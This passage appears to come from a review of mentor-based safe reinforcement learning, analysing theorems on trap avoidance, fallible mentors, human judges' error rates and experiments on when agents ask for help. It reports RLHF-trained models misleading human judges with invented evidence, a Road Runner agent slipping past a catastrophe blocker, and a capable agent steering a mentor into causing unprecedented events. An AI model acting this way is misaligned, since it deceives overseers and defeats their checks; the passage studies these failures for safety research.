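Records of the mentor's past decisions could replace many queries. A hospital may have thousands of old X-rays with the doctors' decisions attached, while the agents of Plaut and colleagues start with no such records. Plaut and colleagues expect that this data could improve their bounds significantly, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole input space with queries. They leave this to future work and don't calculate how many queries it would save.

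By the reasoning behind the familiarity check, the number of queries saved would depend on which states the records cover. A stored decision can replace a query only if its state is within ε of the new one and the mentor took the action the agent is considering. A million records of routine cases would therefore save many routine queries but none about a rare emergency.

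## When the mentor errs or cannot recognise a trap

A stored decision, like a fresh answer to a query, is only as good as the mentor who gave it. Kosoy's theorem applies only to mentors who could not enter a trap. The other theorems also cover mentors who could, but the agent may then be no safer than the mentor. The papers contain little about what happens when a real mentor makes mistakes, but their descriptions of the algorithms are precise enough to work it out.

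### A mentor who slips once in 10,000 times

Kosoy's agent asks the mentor only if, under some surviving hypothesis, the mentor has exactly zero chance of taking the action the agent is considering. The agent therefore treats a chance of one in 10,000 the same as a chance of one half.

Suppose the mentor in Heaven or Hell knows which world it is in but picks the wrong action once in 10,000 times, and the agent's hypotheses describe this correctly. The agent begins by drawing one of the two worlds at random. If it draws world A, its policy recommends action 1. In world B the mentor would take action 1 with probability 0.0001, which isn't zero, so the agent takes action 1 without asking. Half the time the agent has drawn the wrong world and ends up in Hell, which makes it 5,000 times as likely as the mentor to end up there. With a mentor who never errs, the same agent asks once and always reaches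 Heaven.

One could fix this by replacing zero with a threshold, so that the agent acts alone only if, under every surviving hypothesis, the mentor would take the same action with probability at least, for example, 0.001. The agent then asks the mentor in Heaven or Hell, and its risk falls to the mentor's 0.0001. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this version, which also loses some of the original's tolerance for unskilled mentors, because a threshold can separate good actions from fatal ones only if the mentor takes the good ones clearly more often. For example, no threshold works if the mentor takes the best action once in 1,000 times and a fatal one just as often.

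The designer could instead leave slips out of the hypotheses, so that the agent assumes the mentor never enters a trap. The agent would then treat a single slip as proof that an action is safe. Take the delivery robot, whose direct route carries a 1% risk of destruction on each trip. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: either the direct route is dangerous and the mentor never takes it, or it is harmless and the mentor takes it on a tenth of trips. The real mentor knows about the danger but takes the direct route by mistake once in 1,000 trips.

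If the agent discards hypotheses below 1%, it has to see the mentor choose the detour about 44 times before it discards the hypothesis that the direct route is harmless. The chance that the mentor slips during those 44 queries is about 4%. If that happens, the probability of the correct hypothesis, that the route is dangerous, drops to zero at once, because that hypothesis assumed a mentor who never takes the direct route. The agent then takes the direct route on every trip and completes about 99 more deliveries on average, while the mentor working alone would last about 100,000 trips.

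### Inheriting the mentor's risk

An agent with a mentor-relative guarantee can't do much worse than its mentor, but it inherits all of the mentor's risk. A mentor who is safe with probability 0.9999 on each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has zero regret but the same 37% chance of survival.

| Mentor's risk per step | Survival over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Over 100,000 steps |
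|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Plaut and colleagues accept this limit, so they require a mentor who is almost always safe. They add that their bounds hold at each finite horizon, so the bounds limit how quickly the agent becomes unsafe even with a mentor who will eventually cause a catastrophe.

Their theorems also treat consistent mistakes differently from random ones, because they assume the mentor has a fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same state. If a doctor always misreads one kind of shadow on an X-ray, the agent learns to misread it too and has no regret. The assumption fails for a doctor who occasionally misreads an X-ray when tired, because no fixed policy agrees with all of the doctor's answers.

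Plaut and colleagues assume that at least one policy in the class agrees with every answer the mentor gives. Without such a policy, the limit on added risk in the earlier one-dimensional example would rise from 0.32 to 5.6, which is too high to guarantee anything. Random mistakes by the mentor also undermine the familiarity check, because one stored mistake makes the wrong action look familiar in every nearby state.

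In principle, though, an agent can filter out random slips by learning what the mentor usually does. Suppose the mentor makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 steps, and the agent makes 10,000 queries over a million steps. If the agent does what the mentor usually does on all the other steps, only the queries expose it to slips, and it has a 37% chance of surviving, compared with less than one in 10⁴³ for the mentor working alone. The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wouldn't gain this advantage, because it treats slips as part of the mentor's policy and reproduces them about as often as the mentor makes them.

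Asking more often is therefore not always safer. With 2,000 queries instead of 10,000, the agent that filters out slips would have an 82% chance of surviving, if it had still learned the mentor's usual behaviour correctly. Once it has learned that behaviour, each further query in a familiar state only adds risk.

### When the mentor sets a precedent

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee for their pessimistic agent no longer covers an event once it has happened, even if the mentor caused it. Suppose the mentor drives through a red light once and nothing bad happens. Before that, the agent had to consider a twin world in which running a red light ends all reward. The next reward rules out that world, so the agent may now run red lights whenever this saves time.

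According to a corollary in the paper, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably see no use in causing an unprecedented event as a step towards reward, but this protection ends once the mentor causes the event.

Some protection may remain, because "running a red light for the second time" is also an event with its own twin world, and the theorem applies to it. But after each further precedent, the designer has to rely on a more complicated event, which generally takes more pessimism to prevent.

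A rare lapse by the mentor can also become the agent's habit. Cohen and Hutter give an example where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, heads (1 point) and tails (half a point). They prove that in the long run the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, and so does better than the mentor. But if running a red light saves time and the mentor does it once in 10,000 junctions, the agent may start doing it at every junction.

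A very pessimistic agent will still almost certainly avoid actions the mentor would never take. But if the mentor might take any action by accident, there are no such actions, so this doesn't help.

Delayed harm makes precedents more dangerous. Suppose the mentor approves a pesticide that will ruin the farmland in ten years. The next day's reward rules out the twin world in which reward stops immediately. A world in which reward stops ten years later still fits the evidence, and the agent may keep considering it. But with one step per day and a discount factor of 0.99, everything after those ten years has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁶, so that possibility would hardly deter the agent from approving the pesticide again.

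### Avoiding a trap without recognising it

As Cohen and Hutter note, people can often avoid a complicated failure that they wouldn't recognise in another agent's actions. Suppose a machine accepts 50 commands, and one particular sequence of 20 commands destroys it. Someone who entered 20 commands at random would have about a one in 10³⁴ chance of entering that sequence. A mentor can therefore operate the machine safely without knowing that the sequence exists. But an agent searching for high reward might find the sequence and propose it because its first 19 commands yield high reward. The mentor can then no longer rely on the sequence being unlikely, and has to understand what the commands do to judge the proposal.

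A mentor who demonstrates actions is unlikely to fall into a complicated trap by chance, but many delayed traps are simple. Suppose one of ten equally attractive treatments causes a fatal illness 20 years later, and nobody knows this yet. A doctor who demonstrates by choosing among them at random picks the fatal one 10% of the time, while a doctor who judges proposals approves it whenever it is proposed. Experience doesn't help either doctor, because the results arrive too late. Under Kosoy's main definition, the demonstrating doctor is not a sane mentor, although no doctor with the same knowledge could do better. Under the alternative definition, which is based on the mentor's own beliefs, this doctor would be sane.

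A mentor's habits also keep the mentor out of situations they couldn't handle, but the agent may still enter them. Suppose a route has ten unusual turnings, and the mentor takes each with 1% probability. The mentor would take all ten only once in 10²⁰ trips. Kosoy's agent may take all ten if its policy recommends them, because the mentor might take each one. It may then ask for help in a place the mentor has never seen, and the theorem covers this only by assuming that the mentor is sane there too. The imitator is much less likely to get there, because its chance of taking each turning is at most slightly higher than the mentor's.

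The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues is also unlikely to reach states the mentor would avoid. If it does reach one, they calculate regret using what the mentor would earn there. Suppose a robot car ends up on an icy mountain road that a rally driver could get it down, but where the mentor would crash. That state is then treated as being as bad as one nobody could escape, which is reasonable if only the mentor can help. The theorem therefore protects the agent by keeping such visits rare, and doesn't guarantee good advice when they happen.

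### How often people catch errors in AI output

Several experiments measure how well people judge AI output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the study, 35 people had three minutes each to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

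Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often afterwards. The researchers also measured how often people approved wrong outputs, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. They used two versions of the training for question answering, one based on ratings of similar answers and one on general user preferences.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
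|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote.

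The models were small even for 2024, and the judges worked under time pressure. For programming, the training signal was also crude, because a program earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this signal because it resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. The experiment suggests that training a model to win approval can raise a judge's error rate.

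More recent experiments give people more time or use people with more relevant expertise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's program passed the checks provided but contained a defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

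Skill helped, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than others. The success rate also varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of mistake.

Participants noticed defects much more readily when the checks failed visibly, and a visible failure may have made them more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with a correct program came in between. This comparison is small, but the pattern would matter for an agent that rarely makes visible mistakes, because its mentor would see a long run of good proposals before the fatal one.

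In *EduPanel* (2026), a group of three AI agents rated teaching videos, and the researchers planted errors in the ratings to test whether experts would catch them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. Even when they disagreed with an AI rating, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

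Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not help a mentor judge it more accurately. In the first of three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed record of a computer-using agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

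Success rates like these would be far too low to keep an agent out of traps. Suppose a judge has the same rates as the *EduPanel* experts, and one proposal in 100 is fatal. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge would approve about 5.6 of the ten fatal ones and reject about 99 of the harmless ones. The chance of getting through all 1,000 safely would be below 1%. Because the judge would cut the risk by a little less than half, raising that chance to 99% would require the agent to propose a fatal action no more than once in 56,000 proposals.

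None of these experiments involved real irreversible harm, and people might be more careful with a patient's life than with a programming exercise. The experiments also had people judge someone else's work rather than demonstrate a task themselves. They show that people often miss others' mistakes, but they don't measure how often a surgeon or pilot would make a fatal mistake of their own.

### Several mentors

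Most of these theorems assume a single mentor who always answers. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is an exception, since its benchmark is the best of several mentors. Several mentors could also check each other.

Suppose three mentors vote on each action, and each makes a fatal slip once in 10,000 steps. If their slips are independent, two of them will slip on the same step only about three times in 100 million. The chance of avoiding a fatal mistake for 10,000 steps is then 99.97%, compared with 37% for one mentor. If one slip in 100 has a cause that affects all three, such as a faulty instrument, the chance falls to about 99%. If they share all their mistakes because they trained from the same textbook, the chance is 37%, the same as with one mentor.

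The vote wouldn't help Kosoy's agent without a further change. There would still be a tiny chance that the majority enters a trap, so the agent in Heaven or Hell would go ahead without asking, as before. Voting on each step separately can also produce a sequence of steps that no mentor would choose. Two surgeons may each have a safe plan for an operation, but switching from one plan to the other halfway through may be fatal.

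With several judges, a simple rule is to let any one of them veto a proposal. If three judges each had the *EduPanel* rates and made independent mistakes, they would catch 82% of fatal proposals and reject 27% of harmless ones. Five judges would catch 94% and reject 41%.

Some evidence of shared blind spots comes from AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30; together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and human mentors may have different blind spots. But a plan can also be dangerous because it lacks a precaution, and adding judges won't help if all of them overlook missing steps.

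Choosing mentors with different expertise could reduce the overlap. Cohen and colleagues note that the right mentor depends on which failures are most worrying, so an agent that flies aircraft should have a pilot as its mentor, and one that performs surgery should have a surgeon. A hospital could extend this idea by letting an anaesthetist and a surgeon each veto actions based on the risks they know best.

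### Mentors who may decline to answer

A mentor who is unsure could say so instead of guessing. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are unfamiliar to the mentor, who makes a fatal mistake in 1% of those and one in a million of the rest. If the mentor answers every time, the agent's chance of survival is about 36%. If the mentor declines the unfamiliar ones and the agent can wait safely for someone else, the chance rises to 99%. In Heaven or Hell, the agent has to choose immediately, so declining only leaves the decision to the agent, which knows even less than the mentor.

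The mentor also has to know when to decline, and confidence seems to be a poor guide. If the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues had declined to approve a program whenever their confidence was 3 or lower, they would have avoided at most nine of their 43 misses. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on the others. A rule requiring a minimum amount of checking might therefore work better than one based on confidence, although the study didn't test such a rule.

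Declining can also greatly increase the number of queries. Kosoy's limit on queries depends on the agent learning something from each one. If the mentor declines exactly where the hypotheses disagree, and would do so under all of them, the agent learns nothing and may have to ask again every time it returns there.

### Finding out how reliable a mentor is

An agent could also try to learn how far to trust its mentor. Kosoy's framework allows this because each hypothesis describes both an environment and a mentor. The agent's list of hypotheses could include one in which the mentor is careful by day and careless at night, but the theorem wouldn't cover that list because it requires the mentor to be sane under every hypothesis.

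Learning a mentor's reliability from outcomes takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a mentor's risk of a fatal mistake is below one in 10,000 per decision, one needs about 30,000 decisions without such a mistake. For a risk below one in a million, one needs about three million. If the harm is delayed, even a perfect record may only mean that it hasn't appeared yet.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and could provide evidence sooner. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person does after serious food poisoning, but their model doesn't include this. If 100 near misses occurred for every fatal mistake, a fatal risk of one in 10,000 would mean one near miss in 100 decisions, and a few hundred decisions would give a rough estimate of the fatal risk. But this requires knowing the ratio, which may be quite different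 for a kind of trap nobody has met before.

Planting known errors, as several of these experiments did, measures a judge's reliability without risking real harm. But Litvak cautions that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. The measurement can also go out of date. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model further made most of the judges less accurate, so a test on the earlier version would have overstated their accuracy on the later one.

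## Experiments on when trained agents ask for help

Even a reliable mentor can prevent a mistake only if the agent asks in time. In the theorems, the agent uses a list of hypotheses or a measure of distance between states to decide when to ask. Most trained agents have neither, so experiments with reinforcement-learning agents test simpler triggers, such as the agent's uncertainty about its next action.

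### The coin in the wrong place

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several triggers for asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The agent scores 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing if it hits a monster or runs out of time. They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. On the test levels, the agent tended to jump over the coin and keep running, because running to the right had always been enough in training.

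The mentor was a second program, trained on the test levels. Each time the agent asked for help, the mentor chose the action for one step. The researchers ran each rule on 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking.

Five rules for asking used the probabilities that the agent's network gives to the possible actions. Depending on the rule, the agent asked when its highest probability was low, when the probability of the action it had drawn was low, when the raw score behind either probability was low, or when the probabilities were spread too evenly. The thresholds came from the training levels. For example, when the threshold was the 20th percentile of the highest probabilities seen in training, the agent asked on about 20% of steps.

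All five rules did better than the agent alone, even when the agent asked very rarely, and no rule was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. These late queries still helped, presumably because the mentor could sometimes turn the character around, but they would not help if the character had already stepped into a trap.

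Two more rules used Deep SVDD, a detector of unusual inputs. It trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point, and flags any input that lands far from that point. The detector did barely better than the uncertainty rules when it used the game image, but clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation of the image.

### Asking at random

None of these seven rules outperformed an agent that asked at random. When agents asked equally often, asking at random did significantly better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the unfamiliarity detector.

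Trinh and colleagues suspect that random queries did well because many of them came early. Suppose the character takes 50 steps to reach the coin. An agent that asks on a random 10% of steps gets about five steps of help on the way, while an agent that asks only at the wall gets none. Asking at random works when a mistake takes many steps to develop. In Heaven or Hell, the random asker would make the one decision that matters without help nine times out of ten.

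To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two more programs to decide at each step whether the agent or the mentor should act. These programs learned on the test levels with the mentor present, which designers could rarely arrange in practice. Both did far better than every other rule, and even better than the mentor playing alone.

The first program received the game image. It asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation, and asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin, since the coin's position never mattered in training.

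If so, no trigger that relies only on this representation can respond to a misplaced coin. Plaut and colleagues' familiarity check would have the same problem if it measured distances in this representation, because a level with the coin in the middle would look like one without it.

More varied training can remove this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it wherever it was placed. But the designer has to know in advance which feature to vary, and a mentor is most useful for changes that nobody anticipated.

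### The same question in 19 environments

The same research group then ran a much larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), which tested 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent had mastered an easier or more familiar version of each task but had never worked with the mentor before the test. It could hand control to the mentor at any step and take it back at any later step.

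Each query reduced the agent's reward by a fraction α of the mentor's average reward per step. If the mentor earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, each query deducts 0.05 points, so an agent that hands over the whole task earns about 5 points. At α = 1, it earns about 0. The researchers tested each method at several values of α and combined the results into one score.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Rules based on the agent's action probabilities or raw scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, but in CoinRun the best version of Deep SVDD had done better than such rules. These results don't support a general ranking of triggers.

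The ideal rule in this comparison was again a program trained on the test tasks with the mentor present. The practical rules came close to it in only three environments. One of these was LavaGap, a grid puzzle in which stepping into lava is fatal. The agent was confident on safe ground and uncertain near the lava, so its uncertainty was a good sign of danger. But it had already trained on a smaller grid with lava, so this kind of danger was not new to it.

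The gap was widest for the robot arm. In a box-packing task, the best practical rule scored 0.73, while even the weakest version of the ideal rule scored 0.83, about 14% more. In the other four tasks, the ideal rule led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Since a designer may have to choose a threshold for asking without testing with the real mentor, they chose it on the training tasks, with the trained agent playing the mentor and a less trained copy playing the agent. Choosing the threshold that performed best in the actual test made little difference in most environments. Replacing the simple threshold with the ideal rule's learned policy brought large gains in ten of the 19 environments. The main weakness was therefore the rules, since a single threshold on a single number can't express a good strategy for asking.

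### A person who blocks fatal actions

Earlier experiments dealt more directly with mistakes that must never happen. In the human-blocking tests by Saunders and colleagues, the agent never had to decide when to ask for help, because a person watched every frame for four and a half hours, and then a program that imitated the person, called the blocker, took over.

The researchers chose one kind of catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not enter a zone at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. They picked only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, so the mentor needed no skill at the game. The blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, but not in Road Runner.

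The Road Runner agent had an incentive to get past the blocker, because dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, which earned more points than the harder second level. After about 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it. The blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike anything in its training data. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker. This cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

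The experiment also showed why the blocker had to stay on permanently. The researchers trained other agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe instead of being blocked, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids an action, it stops seeing the consequences, and further training can erase what it learned about them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between about one in a billion and 30%. The theorems that queries become rare assume an agent that doesn't forget in this way.

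The human time needed is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the blocker has to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that already mostly avoids the zone attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so a person would have to watch for about 110 days to collect enough examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with dangerous ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that it would take at least a year.

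Later researchers tried to reduce this labour. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) adds a learned model of the environment so that the agent needs less human oversight. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training robots, uses a second learning agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

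### Learning to recognise what cannot be undone

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect irreversible states and call for help, so that nobody has to watch the agents. A state is "irreversible" here if the agent can't get out of it by itself, as when a robot arm knocks an object off the table. A person can put the object back, so these states are not traps in the strict sense.

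The PAINT method trains a classifier to estimate whether the current state is reversible. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks for a reset. A person then resets the environment and labels some of the states the agent has visited since the last reset, and the agent learns to avoid those that led to trouble.

Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person can find the first one by repeatedly halving the record, which takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. In a maze with trenches, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states, while the safe-learning methods in the comparison needed a label for every state.

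In two robot-arm tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the agent asked for 80 and 124 resets, or about one every 25,000 steps. The requests became rarer as training went on. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many resets on these tasks. A simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

The agent asks for help only after it classifies its state as irreversible, and it has to get stuck many times to learn what to avoid. In the maze, it took random actions after detecting an irreversible state to collect more examples, and removing this step slowed its learning. This strategy makes sense only if someone can always undo the damage.

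Xie and colleagues also bound the reward lost through classifier errors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of at most 0.001 in every state, the loss can be as much as about 20% of the range of possible total reward. Keeping the error that low in *every* state is hard for a learned classifier, especially in states it has never seen.

### Mentors of falling quality

Most of these experiments use a single competent mentor. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) compares four mentors, from one with good rules for the task to one that chooses at random. In the first test, two agents must reach a goal together on a five-by-five grid without falling into pits. The second test is Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs.

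Before the main training, the agents go through a trial phase that measures how useful the mentor is. The result is 0 for a mentor no better than chance and 1 for one that allows the highest possible score, and it sets how often the agents follow the mentor at first. On the grid, the second mentor led to a total reward of 1,700, compared with 930 for the random mentor and a maximum of 3,800. Its result is therefore 770/2,870, or about 0.27, which the researchers round up to 0.3.

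| Mentor | Grid: total reward | Grid: initial reliance | Pommerman: total reward | Pommerman: initial reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3,560 | 1 | 58,000 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1,700 | 0.3 | 35,000 | 0.7 |
| Third | 1,030 | 0.1 | −16,000 | 0.4 |
| Random | 930 | 0 | −63,000 | 0 |

In the main training, the agents followed the mentor less and less until they acted entirely on their own. On the grid, agents with poorer mentors eventually performed about as well as those with the best mentor, but needed more games to do so.

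This tolerance for bad mentors depends on mistakes being recoverable. The paper proves that the agents' learning converges even with a hostile mentor, but the proof assumes that the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that can fall into a permanent trap can't do this. The trial phase is also risky, because the agents discover that a mentor is bad by following its advice. The paper suggests running this phase in simulation or in settings where safety is not at stake.

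*Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later gave agents all four mentors at once. Its algorithm rates each mentor separately from the agent's own policy. In Pommerman, the algorithm followed the better mentors more often than competing algorithms did, and was better at avoiding the bad ones.

In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) deliberately made a mentor worse. For mentors, they used simple controllers of the kind that already run many industrial machines, and they compared five ways for an agent to learn from one. The agent could consult the controller at any step without penalty.

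In one task, a simulated aircraft has to fly in a circle without crashing, and the highest possible score is 10,000. An agent without a mentor scored about −6,100. Even with a weak mentor's help, four of the five methods scored between 9,291 and 9,651. The fifth scored 3,211 because it could make only limited corrections to the mentor's actions, and the mentor's errors were too large for that. But it was the only method whose score stayed positive when the researchers disturbed the controls or the sensor readings after training.

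The researchers then mistuned the mentor's settings during training. The method with the highest original score, which lets the mentor fly at first and never consults it again, fell from 9,651 to −6,590, slightly below the score with no mentor. Another method, which keeps choosing between the mentor's action and its own, fell from 9,409 to −4,745. Continued access to the mentor helped a little but did not make up for the poor advice during training.

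### Paying for weak advice

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) varied the penalty for each query and used mentors that were often wrong. The agent learns to find objects in BabyAI, a simple grid world, and can ask its mentor, a small language model, which action to take. Before deciding whether to ask, it predicts the possible answers and estimates how much each would improve its result. It asks only if a cautious estimate of the benefit exceeds the penalty. It also checks the mentor's answer against its own estimates before following it.

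The table gives results for the smaller of two mentors, with 1.5 billion parameters. The queries are totals over 60 episodes.

| When the agent asks | First task: score | First task: queries | Second task: score | Second task: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the estimated benefit exceeds the price | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

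With this mentor, always asking was worse than never asking, because bad advice kept overriding a policy that was improving. Asking selectively helped in the first task but made no significant difference in the second. A larger mentor with 7 billion parameters gave almost the same results.

Larger penalties for querying made the agent ask for help less often, as intended. In the first task, it asked for help about four times per episode with no penalty, about once every two episodes with a penalty of 0.01, and never with a penalty of 0.05.

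The agent was much less successful at choosing when to ask. Shihab and colleagues compared it with agents that made the same number of queries at random times. The trained agent did better in only one of four combinations of task and mentor, and it never did significantly better than an agent that made all its queries early. Most of the benefit therefore came from making a small number of queries rather than from timing them well.

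When the researchers corrupted half of the mentor's answers, the check let through about 47% of the corrupted answers and 65% of the correct ones. Because it blocked so much good advice, the agent's average score was slightly lower with the check than without it. Blocking half of the bad answers might matter far more than this loss if one bad answer could lead to a trap, but no answer in these tasks could.

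### Restarts and tireless mentors

Almost all of these experiments restart the agent after a failure and measure its average performance over many episodes. This can make an agent look much safer than it would be with only one life, over which small risks add up. Saunders and colleagues came closest to the right test by counting every catastrophe during training and aiming for none.

Most of the mentors were also programs that answered instantly at every step, and many had trained on the test environment or followed a script written for it. Danesh and colleagues note that simulated mentors may lack people's variability and biases, and that the burden of a real query can vary with the situation. A person may also need time to understand what is happening before taking over. An agent that asks one step before a crash would get help in these simulations, but probably not from a human driver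 who was looking elsewhere.

The experiments with bad mentors have the same limitation. Falling into a pit on the grid or crashing the aircraft ends only the current episode, so an agent can follow bad advice, fail, and learn to trust the mentor less. None of these experiments tests a fallible mentor in an environment where the agent gets no further attempts after a fatal mistake.

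## When the agent is more capable than its mentor

In most of these experiments, the mentor is better at the task than the agent. When the agent is better, the theorems differ on how much it can achieve.

### How far each guarantee lets the agent go

Suppose the delivery robot can also use a safe back street, which takes 12 steps instead of the detour's 20. A trip by the back street earns 88 points, or about 7.3 per step, compared with 4 per step on the detour. The mentor usually takes the detour but uses the back street on one trip in 100.

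That is enough for Kosoy's agent, which learns from the mentor that the back street is safe and from the rewards that it is better. In the long run, the agent takes the street on almost every trip. Its advantage over the mentor can be very large when a task requires many good decisions in a row. A chess player who finds the best move a tenth of the time plays 40 best moves in a row about once in 10⁴⁰ games. With this player as its mentor, Kosoy's agent could eventually do so in every game, but only because the player has some chance of making each of those moves. If the mentor never used the back street, it would not be sane, so the theorem would not apply, and the agent would almost certainly never take the street by itself.

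The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues never observes rewards, so it cannot discover that the back street is better. If the mentor always takes the detour, the agent does too, and its regret is zero.

The pessimistic agent is in between. It at least matches its mentor in the long run and may do better, but Cohen and Hutter have no general result on how much better.

| Agent | Benchmark in the theorem | Can the agent do better than its mentor? |
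|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's agent | Best possible policy | Yes, by choosing well among actions the mentor might take |
| Pessimistic agent | Mentor | Yes, but by no guaranteed amount |
| Agent with a familiarity check | Mentor | Not by design, since it never sees rewards |

### The coin-flip example

Cohen and Hutter use a coin-flip example to show how the pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor. Heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point, so the mentor, who tosses a fair coin, averages ¾ of a point per step. The following proof shows that the agent picks heads more than half the time.

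1. In the long run, the agent's value is at least about ¾ at every step, because it matches the mentor's. Apart from rare queries, nothing in the example is random, so the discounted rewards the agent actually receives must also average at least about ¾.
2. Take any late step on which the agent picks tails, and suppose that heads never get ahead of tails from then on. Earlier rewards count for more, so the agent's best option under this restriction is to alternate between tails and heads. This is worth ½ + ½ × γ/(1 + γ).
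3. With γ = 0.99, that comes to 0.7487, which is less than ¾. Heads must therefore get ahead at some point, and the proof shows that this happens within 734 steps.
4. The same argument applies to the next tails after that, and so on, which keeps the overall share of heads above half.

The guaranteed improvement is tiny. With γ = 0.99, the proof shows only that the agent picks heads on at least 50.07% of steps, which raises its average reward from 0.75 to about 0.7503. The agent might do far better, but its pessimism could also prevent that. For example, it might still consider it possible that a long enough run of heads ends all reward.

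The example also reveals a gap in the agent's protection against unprecedented events. Suppose an observer watches the choices and suspects that the coin favours heads. The observer will probably never become 99% certain that the coin is unfair if the mentor makes every toss, but eventually will if the agent is in charge, however pessimistic the agent is. A sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly never causes an unprecedented event itself, so the mentor must usually make the toss that brings the observer to 99%. The agent picks heads often enough to bring the observer close, then queries the mentor, who tosses one more heads. A capable agent could similarly create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor has extraordinary consequences.

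### The informal case for outperforming people

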